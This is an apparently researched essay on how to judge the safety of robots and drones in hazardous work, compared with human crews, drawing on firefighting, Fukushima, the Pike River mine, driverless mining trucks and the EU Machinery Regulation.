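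Those who would hold crews back have the stronger case when the robot is nearly as good as the crew. Ralph Terrazas, then the Los Angeles fire chief, said of the RS3 that he could accept losing a machine but not a firefighter, according to Power Systems Design's *Taking a Survey of Firefighting Robotics*. Strawser's principle against unnecessary risk also supports holding crews back, but only if the safer method would work as well. A robot that succeeds 50 per cent of the time doesn't meet that condition when a crew would succeed 60 per cent of the time.

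The opposing view is that a fire service exists to rescue people. Fire Engineering's article on search criticizes some departments because their mission statements no longer mention rescue or saving lives. Reilly, in *The Incident Commander and Risk Management*, argues that a commander should manage risk and not be averse to it. Firefighters' professional duty also gives them a reason to go in even when the expected gain to the resident only slightly exceeds the expected harm to themselves. And a commander probably knows far better what a trained crew can do in a burning house than what a robot can do there. If the robot's 50 per cent is really 30, holding the crew back lowers the resident's chances by 30 percentage points instead of ten.

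Blame may also distort the decision. Fire Engineering's *Risk Management on the Fireground* explains that after a firefighter dies, the International Association of Fire Fighters, the main American union, asks whether it was appropriate for that person to be in the building. The commander will find that question much harder to answer if a robot was standing unused outside. If the commander sends the robot and the resident dies, people may think nothing could have been done, because nobody can see how much better her chances would have been with a crew. Commanders could therefore come to favour robots even where robots save fewer people. A department could limit this by recording, after each rescue attempt with a robot, how long the robot took to reach the person and how long a crew would probably have taken.

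Often the best option is to use both a robot and a crew. The fire chiefs already suggest that crews sometimes knock down a fire with large water jets before they enter, and a robot can do this from closer than a person safely could. Suppose that this would halve the crew's risk to 0.01, but that the resident's chance of survival falls by three percentage points for every minute the crew waits. If the water doesn't help her, waiting more than 20 seconds adds more to her risk than it removes from the crew's. If cooling the fire raises her chance of survival by nine points, the limit rises to 3 minutes and 20 seconds. So a robot is far more useful if it is already in position when the crew arrives than if it has to be brought from across town.

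Sending both the robot and the crew is also risky, because a 1.6-tonne vehicle trailing a hose can block a doorway. If the robot has a 1 in 50 chance of stalling in the only entrance, and a stall cuts the resident's chance of survival by 40 percentage points, this adds 0.008 expected deaths. That would cancel most of the 0.01 saved by halving the crew's risk. Sending the robot through a different opening, if there is one, would avoid the problem.

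### Should a robot go where the rule keeps people out?

The rule forbids crews from taking risks for what is already lost, because a firefighter's life is worth more than a ruined building. This reason doesn't apply to a robot, which has no life to lose, and sending one may be worthwhile because the commander could be wrong about whether anyone is alive. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody is alive in a part of the building the commander has judged lost, and that a robot could save such a person one time in five. The robot would then save one life in every 250 attempts. A crew with the same success rate, and the same 0.02 expected deaths per attempt as before, would lose five firefighters for each life saved.

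Scouting is the most promising use of robots and drones. San Diego Metro Zone's *Wide-Rise Response* (2025), a policy for very large low buildings, warns that searching big open or industrial spaces in a severe fire can be ineffective and dangerous, and suggests that targeted searches may work better. Robots and drones could help choose where to search. DroneLife (2026) reports that at a conference in March 2026, Mike Leo of New York's fire department described combining data from drones and ground robots to get a fuller picture of an incident, and presented this as an emerging field.

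But a robot that finds someone alive may bring firefighters back into the danger it was meant to spare them. Suppose that sending a crew into the written-off part of the building would lead to 0.30 expected deaths among them, and that they would have a 40 per cent chance of saving a survivor. While there is only a 2 per cent chance that anyone is alive, the expected gain from going in is 0.008 lives, and the commander is right to refuse. If the robot's camera then shows a person moving and the robot can't carry her, the expected gain rises to 0.40 lives, more than the crew's expected deaths. *Safety 101* calls such a person a known endangered life. Going in may now be the right decision, but it is still extremely dangerous, and the crew will have watched her on the screen. Before it sends the robot, a department should decide what level of danger would still keep people out.

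If nobody can be alive inside and the fire can't spread, the robot protects only property. It may still be worth sending, because a damaged robot costs less than a lost warehouse. But any risk it adds for people in the street is then not offset by the chance of saving a life, and a commander who would never sacrifice a firefighter to save a building has no better reason to sacrifice a pedestrian. The robot is also unavailable for the next alarm, when people might need rescuing.

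The range of places that only robots can enter will change as protective gear improves. *Fire-suited robot dog withstood 1,832 Fahrenheit blaze in tests* (Tyson, 2026) reports that a Chinese robot in a protective suit worked for ten minutes at that temperature, about 1,000°C, while its battery stayed below 110°F (43°C). Its developers plan to test the 6-millimetre material for human firefighters soon. Better suits wouldn't stop a roof from collapsing, but they could let a crew survive in some rooms that only a robot can enter today. A robot used in those rooms would then have to be compared with a human crew rather than with sending nobody, which would remain the alternative in places people still can't enter.

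## Disaster sites that no person can enter

The human-level standard compares a robot with the human crew it would replace, so it is meaningless for judging robots at sites where commanders would send nobody. An assessor who recorded zero harm for the absent crew would have to reject every robot that could hurt anyone. An assessor who imagined a crew going in anyway might expect so many deaths that almost any robot would pass.

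The assessor has to ask instead what happens if the robot stays outside. The baseline may be doing nothing, waiting for better conditions or equipment, or using another tool. Sending the robot reduces total deaths if

expected deaths if it goes < expected deaths if it does not.

The same comparison can be made separately for each group. Neither version counts sparing a worker as a benefit of the robot, because no worker would be at the site, as in the Los Angeles buildings that firefighters had already left.

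Small robots searched the rubble of the World Trade Center after the attacks of September 2001. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004), written by the roboticist Robin Murphy, who took part in the search, reports that the robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres into the rubble, while one alternative, a camera on a pole, reached 2 metres. The robots also entered gaps too small for a person or a search dog. They found remains but no survivors. However, commanders had to decide whether to use the robots before they knew the outcome, and the robots could search places where nothing else could have found anyone.

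Disaster sites that people "cannot enter" are often physically accessible but too dangerous to enter. *Lessons from Robot-Assisted Disaster Response Deployments*, an account of three missions by a German robotics task force, distinguishes damaged buildings that are very risky for emergency crews to inspect from those that are impossible to inspect. The risky buildings have a human baseline if somebody is willing to order people in. At Chernobyl in 1986, radiation disabled robots that were clearing debris from the roof, and the Soviet authorities sent more than 3,000 soldiers to shovel it off, most for a minute or two each.

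### Fukushima and the dose limit

A tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in March 2011, and three reactors melted down. The ordinary radiation dose limit for radiation workers is 50 millisieverts in any one year and 100 over five years. Japan already had a limit of 100 millisieverts for emergency workers. Within days the government raised it to 250 so that workers could stay on the site longer, and it restored the old limit in December. Six workers received more than 250 millisieverts.

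Changing the limit changes which jobs people can do. In June 2026 TEPCO, which operates the Fukushima plant, began removing fuel from a storage pool on the fifth floor of the Unit 2 reactor building. Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026) gives radiation levels there of up to 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour. In 2012 TEPCO measured about 73,000 millisieverts an hour inside the same unit's containment vessel, the steel shell around the reactor.

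| Place in Unit 2 | Millisieverts per hour | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth floor, 2026 | 5 | 20 hours | 50 hours |
| Containment vessel, 2012 | 73,000 | 5 seconds | 12 seconds |

People can work on the fifth floor, though not for long, so the human-level standard has a meaning there. Suppose the job would take 1,000 hours of human work at 5 millisieverts an hour. That comes to 5,000 millisieverts, or 5 sieverts, shared among at least 100 workers if each stays within 50 millisieverts. Radiation protection bodies commonly assume that each sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. The crew's expected deaths are then

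5 × 0.05 = 0.25.

TEPCO remotely operates the crane that lifts the fuel. Judged by total deaths, the crane would meet the standard if it were expected to cause no more than 0.25 deaths among everyone it might harm.

The same calculation gives an absurd result inside the containment vessel. At the 2012 radiation level, a person would receive 5 sieverts in about four minutes, a dose that kills roughly half of untreated people. Working 1,000 hours in four-minute shifts would take 15,000 people and kill about 7,500 of them. No regulator should approve a robot that killed a thousand people, even though it would cause far fewer deaths than this hypothetical crew.

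### The robots left inside

TEPCO has lost several robots in the reactor buildings. In October 2011, a tracked robot called Quince lost its communication cable on an upper floor of Unit 2 and was left there. In April 2015, a shape-changing robot got stuck in Unit 1's containment vessel after about 10 metres. In February 2017, another robot, nicknamed the Scorpion, stalled on debris in Unit 2 before it reached the area under the reactor, and TEPCO cut its cable and left it behind.

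Nobody died when these machines broke down. Apart from the machines themselves, the main loss was time. Quince's builders delivered improved versions early in 2012, about four months after they lost the first. Eleven months after the Scorpion stalled, a camera on a telescopic pipe finally provided a good view of the area the robot had been heading for. The Scorpion should therefore be compared with this pipe, if engineers could have built it in 2017, rather than with a person in a protective suit.

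How much the lost time matters depends on the work it delays. AFP's *Snake-like robot unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026) reports that about 880 tonnes of hazardous material remain in the plant. TEPCO retrieved its first two samples of melted fuel in November 2024 and April 2025. Together they weighed about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the total.

The benefit of removing so little is what engineers learn from it, since the removal doesn't directly make anyone safer. *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, reports that the first sample contained many small voids, which make the material likely to crumble. This is useful to know before cutting up tonnes of it, because crumbling fuel could produce radioactive dust.

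The next stage uses a robotic arm that is 22 metres long, weighs 4.6 tonnes and has 18 axes of movement, according to IRID (2026), the Japanese research institute that had been developing it since 2017. The arm reached the plant in April 2026, according to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Preparations Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026). On 2 October TEPCO began putting it through an opening in Unit 2's containment vessel. The work should take about half a year, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). TEPCO will use high-pressure water to cut away rails and cables that obstruct the arm, then collect images and three-dimensional data. It expects to start removing debris, probably several grams, in 2027.

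A failure of the arm could mean at least four different things:

| Risk to | What could happen |
|---|---|
| The machine | The arm jams and TEPCO has to abandon it |
| The mission | The jammed arm blocks the opening that the next tool would need |
| Workers | A crew receives radiation while freeing or dismantling the arm |
| The public | Cutting releases dust that escapes, or a delay leaves the fuel in a damaged building for longer |

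An estimate that the arm has a 1 in 10 chance of failing is of little use until the assessor specifies which kind of failure it covers. Losing the machine belongs in a budget, while a failed mission belongs in a safety assessment only if someone is worse off because the work is late or never done. Robots often get stuck at Fukushima, and no stuck robot has killed anyone, but neither fact is enough to decide whether to approve the arm.

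An operator can reduce the danger without making a machine more reliable by changing the order of work, as TEPCO has done in the storage pool. The pool held 587 used fuel assemblies, which are highly radioactive, and 28 unused ones. TEPCO is removing the unused ones first because an accident with them would be less dangerous, so a fault that shows up early would probably do less harm. If the crane had a 1 in 10,000 chance of dropping each assembly, the chance of at least one drop would be about 6 per cent over the whole job but only 0.3 per cent over the first 28.

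Delay is a more realistic option at Fukushima than in a fire. Jiji Press' *TEPCO unveils new robot arm for nuclear debris removal* reports that large-scale removal will begin at Unit 3 in the 2037 financial year or later. Caesium-137, one of the main sources of radiation there, loses half its radioactivity in 30 years, so it will lose about 22 per cent between 2026 and 2037. Robots will presumably improve much more than that. But the damaged buildings are ageing in a country with frequent earthquakes. If waiting a year added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a release that killed 100 people, it would add 0.01 expected deaths. Using a robot that was ready now would then be better than waiting a year for a safer one only if it added fewer than 0.01 expected deaths. The risk and death figures in this example are invented, but an assessor would need real estimates of the same kind to decide.

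### The Pike River mine

Methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand on the afternoon of 19 November 2010. Two men escaped and 29 died. The *Commission's Report* of the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy explains that rescuers could not enter without knowing what gases were in the mine. The monitoring system had stopped working, and for five days the only samples came from near the tops of two shafts, where the air did not represent conditions below.

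A robot with a gas detector could in principle have supplied the missing gas readings. Four days after the explosion, a New Zealand army robot entered the *drift*, the sloping tunnel that led 2.3 kilometres into the mine. Price reports in *Army robot short-circuits* that it travelled about 550 metres, got too wet and broke down. The mine used water jets to cut coal, but nobody seems to have made sure the robot was waterproof.

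A second army robot got further than the first. A third robot, from an Australian water company, had eight cameras and a gas detector, and could handle getting wet. International Coal News reported that it was designed to travel up to 4 kilometres along a tunnel, but might not fit past a loader abandoned in the roadway. Scoop's *Further Robots Recovered* reports that a recovery team found the second and third robots 944 and 953 metres up the drift in 2020. The Australian robot had carried a smaller one, which went further, but none of the three large robots got halfway up the drift.

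Besides breaking down, the robots sent to help find the 29 men could have ignited methane and killed any who were still alive. A spark is enough to ignite methane when it is mixed with the right amount of air, so the mine banned battery-powered devices underground, even wristwatches and cameras. The robots ran on batteries and carried cameras. Critics objected at the time, as International Coal News reported, that the robots were neither *flameproof*, with a casing that keeps an ignition inside from spreading, nor *intrinsically safe*, with circuits that carry too little energy to ignite gas.

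Further explosions followed on 24, 26 and 28 November. The Royal Commission thought that a fire or hot coal underground could have ignited them, and there is no evidence that a robot did. But the commission had to infer the causes without examining the site, as it explains in *The likely cause of the explosions*.

To see how much ignition risk could be acceptable, suppose the men were alive and would have a 20 per cent chance of survival if rescuers waited for gas samples from a new borehole. Suppose the robot's information would raise that to 22 per cent, provided it didn't ignite the gas, and that an ignition would kill everyone. The robot improves their chances only if

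(1 − chance of ignition) × 0.22 > 0.20,

which means that the chance of ignition must be below about 9 per cent. If the robot is likely to stop after 550 metres and would therefore raise their chance of survival only to 20.5 per cent, the limit falls to about 2.4 per cent.

This formula leaves out the chance that the men are alive because the robot can save or kill them only if they are. If the men are probably dead, that may be a good reason to keep rescuers out, since rescuers can die whether or not anyone inside is alive, but it isn't a reason to tolerate more danger to the trapped men from a robot.

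The chief coroner found that the men at Pike River died in the first explosion or very shortly afterwards, but rescuers could not be sure of that at the time. In *What happened at Pike River*, the Royal Commission accepts that a laser scan on 24 November probably showed an open box of emergency breathing sets. One of three possible explanations was that someone had survived long enough to look for a set. The commission considered this speculative and did not dispute the coroner's finding.

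The borehole may have been a better alternative, since it produced the information that the robots were supposed to bring back. It reached the bottom of the mine's shaft area on the morning of 24 November and gave rescuers their first representative samples. International Coal News reported from an expert's testimony that he found methane in the explosive range and told the authorities that nobody was to go in. The second explosion followed within minutes.

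On the same day, the police formally asked the United States for an intrinsically safe mine rescue robot, but it never went to New Zealand. Its cable was about 1,000 metres long, and its operators would have had to stay on the surface in case of another explosion, so it could not have reached the end of the drift either. It would have posed much less danger to the men, but it might have helped them little more than the other robots did.

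A gas detector that cut the robot's power when methane rose would also have reduced the danger. According to the Royal Commission, some fixed equipment at the bottom of the mine relied on this method because it was not flameproof or intrinsically safe. On a robot, the cut-out would protect the men but end the mission, since the machine would stop where its readings mattered most. The detector would have to work every time, and it would not prevent sparks from metal striking metal.

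A robot might save a trapped miner or kill him, so the standard has to compare his chance of survival with and without the robot.

### How often disaster robots fail

Failures like those at Pike River were uncommon across the 34 disasters in Murphy's book *Disaster Robotics*, which covers responders' use of robots on the ground, in the air or at sea from 2001 onwards. According to a summary by Texas A&M University (2014), where Murphy works, the robots rarely failed, human error caused more than half of the failures, and responders used them most often in mining disasters. Only 13 failures ended a mission, so "more than half" is based on few cases. Most of the robots were borrowed, and only one American urban search and rescue team owned one.

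An older survey gives a worse picture. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, a thesis that Murphy supervised, gathered 13 studies of ground robots in search and rescue and urban military operations. On average the robots ran for between 6 and 20 hours before something failed, depending on what counted as a failure. If failures come at random at a steady rate, the chance of one during a mission of *t* hours is

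1 − e^(−*t*/*m*),

where *m* is the average time between failures. For a two-hour mission, that gives between 10 and 28 per cent. The two records don't necessarily conflict, since a robot can have a fault and still finish its mission, and these are different robots doing different work.

At sites that people can't enter, Carlson's figures on repairs matter more than the failure rate. In two of the studies, people could fix two-thirds of the failures in the field. A loose track that takes ten minutes to refit in a car park can permanently disable a robot inside a containment vessel. If a robot has a 20 per cent chance of failing on each mission and two-thirds of its failures are repairable, about 7 per cent of missions end in its loss where a technician can reach it, and up to 20 per cent do where nobody can. An approval based on tests in accessible places would understate the risk of losing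 the robot by up to a factor of three.

Newer drone data suggest that missions often go wrong even when the drone works. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres examined the logs of 34 missions that experienced crews flew in Florida after Hurricane Ian in 2022. They counted 51 human errors. None directly caused a drone to fail, but four missions produced no usable result, 27 produced late or degraded results, and only three were free of error. The four failed missions are about 12 per cent of the total, though with so few missions the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 27 per cent.

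Most of the errors were mundane. Crews mislabelled files or returned data in the wrong format, and staff at the base had to fix them in the evening, when commanders needed the results for planning. One crew forgot to switch on the recording and didn't notice afterwards. Commanders use these images to direct searches, so a late map could leave someone waiting on a roof, even though the mislabelled file hurt no bystander and the flight would comply with aviation rules.

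The 51 human errors were split almost evenly between autonomous and manual flying, so autonomy would not necessarily eliminate them. In three of the four failed missions, the autonomous flight software had a bug, and Murphy and colleagues counted a human error because the crews did not fly again with another program. An assessor could just as reasonably blame the software. The share of failures attributed to people therefore depends partly on whether the assessor expects people to save a mission when the machine is faulty.

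### Do emergencies justify lower standards?

The argument for accepting risks in an emergency that would be unacceptable in ordinary work is that people die while regulators wait for proof of safety. If someone trapped under a collapsed building has a 10 per cent chance of survival without a robot and a 30 per cent chance with one, a rule that rejected the robot because it might bring a beam down on her would make her less likely to survive.

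But the trapped woman is still entitled to the same protection as before. Sending the robot is right because it improves her chance of survival, after counting the danger from the beam. If it lowered that chance from 10 to 8 per cent, sending it would be wrong, even in an emergency. The disaster has raised the risk she faces without the robot, so a robot that would be far too dangerous to use around her at home may now give her the best chance of surviving.

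The baseline risk for someone two streets away may not have changed. She is as entitled to protection as she was before a building collapsed nearby, and a drone that falls on her does the same damage. If ordinary rules would allow a search that adds a tiny risk to her in order to save several people, the size of the benefit justifies it and no special exception is needed. If the risk to her is large, the emergency gives the operator a reason to move her out of the way first, but it does not justify ignoring the risk to her.

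In 2011 Japan also set an emergency dose limit for residents. The government evacuated areas where they would probably have received more than 20 millisieverts in a year, twenty times the ordinary limit for the public. Ordering people out at 1 millisievert would have meant a much larger evacuation. Officials have attributed more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the evacuation and its aftermath, so a higher limit could protect residents even though it exposed them to more radiation. The government also applied the 20-millisievert limit to school grounds, which was much harder to defend, and one of its advisers resigned in protest. An emergency can justify a risk that nobody can avoid without causing greater harm, but not this one, because schools could reduce the children's exposure within days by scraping off the topsoil, without moving anyone.

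A more plausible exception is to the evidence required, since a commander may have to use a robot before anyone has tested it in that kind of disaster. In *Professor Robin Murphy*, an interview with Donaldson, Murphy says she normally considers this unethical "because you must not make things worse". She made an exception at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah in 2007, where rescuers lowered a small tracked robot down a borehole 22 centimetres wide to look for six missing miners. Her reason was that all the technology already existed and the manufacturer had only combined it in a new way. Three rescue workers died underground during that disaster, which shows why she was willing to try. Her reason is less convincing, because parts that work well separately can fail when combined.

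Poor evidence can also be a reason to keep a robot out. In the Pike River example, the robot helps only if its chance of igniting the gas is below 9 per cent. If a commander thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 20 per cent, the average is 10.5 per cent, so the robot should stay outside. A test showing that the true figure was 1 per cent would reverse the decision, but nobody has had time to do one, and the shortage of time doesn't make the robot less likely to ignite the gas.

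Emergencies also make the same robot more dangerous. Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, argues that emergencies always reduce what operators can do, because they are tired and under pressure. During the 2018 eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii, her team worked for more than 24 hours straight and had to fly one routine mapping mission three times because the drone failed to record the images correctly on the first two flights. After Hurricane Michael the same year, two crews flew drones in the same area at the same height, and one crew avoided a collision only because it happened to see the other drone. Murphy's own group described both deployments, and they don't establish that accidents increase in emergencies. Still, a regulator who relaxed a limit on crashes during a disaster would be relaxing it when crashes were probably more likely.

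Urgency can also mislead commanders. The Royal Commission on Pike River rejected some critics' claim that rescuers had missed a "window of opportunity" to enter safely just after the first explosion, because nobody can predict when a second explosion will come. It said that belief in such a window had killed many people in mines around the world. An unsafe robot spares the rescuers but can still ignite the gas around any survivors, even though using it may seem a sensible compromise between going in and doing nothing.

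Insisting on proof also delays adoption. Murphy complains that after 2001 people wanted standards for ground robots before adopting them, and that the standards are still being written. "At some point, you've just got to start using them," she told Donaldson. She also says that a robot has to be running within about 20 minutes or its team won't be invited to the next disaster. Mine disasters are so rare that a robot could sit unused for years, so no agency will ever have a long record of how robots perform in real ones.

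Much of the missing evidence can be gathered before a disaster, though. A mine rescue service can hose down a robot, drive it over rubble and test in a chamber whether its circuits ignite methane. The army robot might have got further than 550 metres if someone had tested it with water first. Agencies have less reason to pay for such tests in advance if they can always claim an exception during an emergency. A regulator could therefore excuse only the tests that the emergency made impossible, and let the exception expire when the emergency ends, as Japan did after nine months with its emergency dose limit for workers.

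Ida (2026), in *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*, reports that the government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium on using AI robots and drones in the Fukushima cleanup. Large-scale removal of the fuel is still more than ten years away, so the consortium's members have time to test the machines on mock-ups and should find basic faults, such as a lack of waterproofing, before sending them into the reactor.

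## Workers who remain near the machine

Automating a mine's trucks removes the drivers' risk but not the risk to people who still work with the trucks, and it creates some new risks for them. These workers refuel, repair and load the trucks, and watch them from a control room. If a 400-tonne driverless truck stops on the mine's main road, somebody has to walk up to it and drive it away, whereas an operator can abandon a robot that jams inside a reactor.

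Smaller robots also leave people exposed. At an event described in Hazards Forum's *Robotics and autonomous systems (RAS) Safety*, HSE policy adviser Anneka Wilson pointed out that a robot can work at height more safely than a person but can also fall on someone below. Under a bridge, the person below may be the technician who launched the robot. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a risk assessment for robots on building sites that covers commissioning, troubleshooting and servicing as well as ordinary use.

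Driverless haul trucks have worked in surface mines for more than ten years, so there is some evidence about what happens to the people around them. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports that there were 1,070 of these trucks worldwide in 2022, including 706 in Australia. Many work in the Pilbara, the iron ore region of Western Australia. The trade magazine MINE reports that more than 90 per cent of Rio Tinto's truck fleet there is now autonomous.

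### Keeping trucks and people apart

The control system assigns each truck a path and reserves sections of road for it. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, a code of practice from the Department of Mines and Petroleum (2015), advises mines to keep driverless trucks in a separate area with controlled entrances, and to consider separate roads for light vehicles. Mines should also be able to shut the trucks down in an emergency, and someone who knows the system should brief rescuers before they enter.

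The separation is incomplete, because people still drive the water carts, the graders that level the roads and the excavators that fill the trucks. Their vehicles broadcast their positions and have screens that show the trucks' reserved paths. If a vehicle's virtual safety boundary crosses a truck's path, the truck brakes. Vehicles without this equipment need an escort, because the trucks can detect them only by lidar and radar. A driver who needs to work in an area can lock it electronically, but *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) reports that trucks entered areas that people had forgotten to lock.

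Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 summaries of incidents with driverless trucks that the state regulator published between 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered a truck's reserved path and the truck braked. Seven of these ended in a collision. In another ten incidents, trucks lost their grip on wet roads. The summaries show how incidents happen, but they can't be used to work out how often, because they don't include hours of driving and may not cover every incident.

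In one case, a light vehicle crossed a junction less than 10 metres from a turning truck and didn't stop. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect its driver trusted the truck to brake. The truck braked, but on a wet road it might have slid into the vehicle.

Nobody was hurt when one autonomous truck slid into another at BHP's Jimblebar mine in March 2019, because workers were kept separate from the trucks and none were there, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. Access controls can also fail around trucks with drivers. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes supervisors who entered a controlled area without following the procedure and collided with a conventional haul truck.

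### A collision and a near miss

One night in August 2014, a controller directed a driverless truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and slightly injured the cart's driver. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* also lists poor procedures for planning roads and assigning them in the control system as a cause.

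The near miss happened in December 2019, during a recovery. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and some vehicles lost communications. Two driverless trucks nearby were still connected, but they stopped because the system was keeping a safety bubble around the vehicles that had lost communications. Staff assumed that the trucks had lost their connection and couldn't move, so they sent two operators to drive them away.

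When staff then deactivated the last of the vehicles, the bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous task with two blasts of the horn while the operators were trying to board. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, the trucks were in "exception" mode rather than suspended, so they could restart. The operators hadn't noticed the lights that showed this, and earlier communication faults may have made them less wary. The trucks also could not detect a person about to board. WorkSafe WA recommended that mines define the states in which people can safely approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also suggested that mines consider remote driving, which could remove the need for workers to approach the trucks.

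Burgess-Limerick and colleagues stress that every part of the system worked as designed. They describe another recovery, in October 2018, in which a worker restarted a stopped truck and drove it into the path of a driverless one. His truck was not yet broadcasting its position, and he had no indication of this in the cab. More reliable parts would not have prevented either incident, but a clear signal to the person in the cab or on the ladder might have.

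### Injuries before and after automation

Under the state's code, controls at an autonomous mine should provide "equivalent or better safety performance" than one could reasonably expect without autonomy, even if communications fail. This human-level standard covers workers, but the code doesn't specify whether to compare their safety as a whole or group by group.

Pascoe and colleagues studied one Western Australian mine as it changed from human-driven to driverless trucks between the 2014 and 2018 financial years. They give incidents per million hours of truck operation, from which one can work out the injury rates:

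| | Human-driven | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million truck hours | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries | 136 | 3 |
| Injuries per million truck hours | about 233 | about 6 |

The incident rate fell by only 11 per cent, but the injury rate fell by 97 per cent. Much of the drop in injuries came from removing drivers from seats that jolted their backs, shoulders and necks. The three people hurt around driverless trucks were doing work that people still did. One injured a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, one was hurt when a truck's retarder (a kind of brake) engaged suddenly during a test, and one put a hand into a spinning lidar sensor that seemed to be still.

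The injury rates are calculated per truck hour, which measures drivers' exposure but not technicians'. A driver sits in the truck for the whole hour, while a technician may spend only a few minutes near it. If technicians spent one hour at a truck for every 50 hours it ran, their three injuries would equal about 300 per million hours of exposure, compared with 233 for drivers. The real ratio is unknown, and three injuries are too few for a firm estimate, but the table doesn't show that technicians were safer than drivers.

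The incident rates are also hard to compare. Three-quarters of the driverless incidents were trucks leaving their lanes or detecting a possible collision, which the control system can register automatically. A human driver who drifted out of lane might never have reported it. On the other hand, the mine had filed many driverless incidents under "financial" instead of "safety", and the researchers found them only when they widened their search. The mine was also expanding during these years, and there was no similar mine without automation for comparison.

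Pascoe and colleagues also report that the mine's overall incident rate fell by 91 per cent, from 589 to 51 per million hours. That figure is doubtful because they give an average of 921 for the whole period, which is impossible when the highest rate for any single year is 858. AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* reports BHP's claim that Jimblebar had 75 per cent fewer collision incidents than the company's mines without driverless trucks, but the sites may also differ in their roads and traffic.

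None of these figures measures deaths. Western Australia had five fatal haul truck incidents between 2000 and 2012, so a single mine could go many years without one, with or without autonomous trucks.

Even a large fall in total deaths can leave some workers in more danger than the people the machine replaced. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 truck drivers each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, which makes 0.01 expected deaths. The mine replaces them with driverless trucks, and ten technicians carry out 200 recoveries a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing the technician. The expected deaths fall to

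200 × 1/100,000 = 0.002 a year,

a fifth of the earlier figure. But only ten people share that risk, so each faces 1 in 5,000 a year, twice as much as a driver did. Both figures are below HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. Remote driving that made nine in ten of the recoveries unnecessary would cut each technician's risk from recoveries to 1 in 50,000.

Control room staff are in no danger from the trucks, but their workload affects the safety of people who are. One controller told Pascoe that a single person looked after 25 trucks on average, and another researcher saw controllers go up to six hours without a break. Driverless trucks can't detect that a road is wet, so they depend on people to impose a lower speed limit. In *From truck driver to systems engineer* (Pascoe, 2023), 25 mineworkers described other remaining tasks, such as updating the virtual map of the mine and clearing objects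 that had stopped a truck. A tired controller who clears the wrong object could endanger someone in the pit.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require manufacturers to consider these workers when they design a machine. It replaces a directive from 2006. A Northern Ireland Assembly document on a 2026 amendment that aligns the Regulation with the EU's AI Act gives the same date.

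The Regulation requires "a high level of protection" for people, in particular consumers and professional users. It therefore protects technicians as well as passers-by, but sets no maximum risk of death for either. The manufacturer's instructions must explain how to maintain the machine safely, what to do after a breakdown and, if blockages are likely, how to clear them. They must also state which risks remain despite the safety measures.

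Autonomous mobile machines must also work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery industry association CEMA, explains that a supervisor can also monitor the machine while it works autonomously. The machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, adds that the supervisor must be able to receive the information remotely.

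A supervisor with these powers would not necessarily have prevented the 2019 near miss, because the trucks had already stopped and then restarted without anyone ordering them to. The supervisor would have needed an alert that the trucks were still connected and might move once the other vehicles were deactivated. A supervisor responsible for 25 trucks would also have needed to notice that alert in time.

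The Regulation doesn't cover every robot that does hazardous work. It excludes machines designed for the police or the military, and nuclear equipment if compliance might undermine the safety of the installation. It also leaves drones to aviation law where that law already covers the relevant safety requirements. Member states may add rules to protect workers who install or use a machine, as long as those rules don't allow changes to the machine that are incompatible with the Regulation. So a country could require more training for recovery crews, but might not be able to require a different control system.

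### Volunteers or bystanders?

A regulator may allow remaining workers to face more risk from the machine than the public does if they are volunteers, but workers who are bystanders should have the same protection as the public.

Workers near the trucks arguably take the risk voluntarily, because they know about the trucks, receive pay and training, and can partly control the danger. Under the Western Australian code, mines should consult workers about automation and make everyone on site aware of its hazards. A technician can check a truck's status lights before boarding, and the driver who crossed the junction in front of a turning truck created much of the risk himself.

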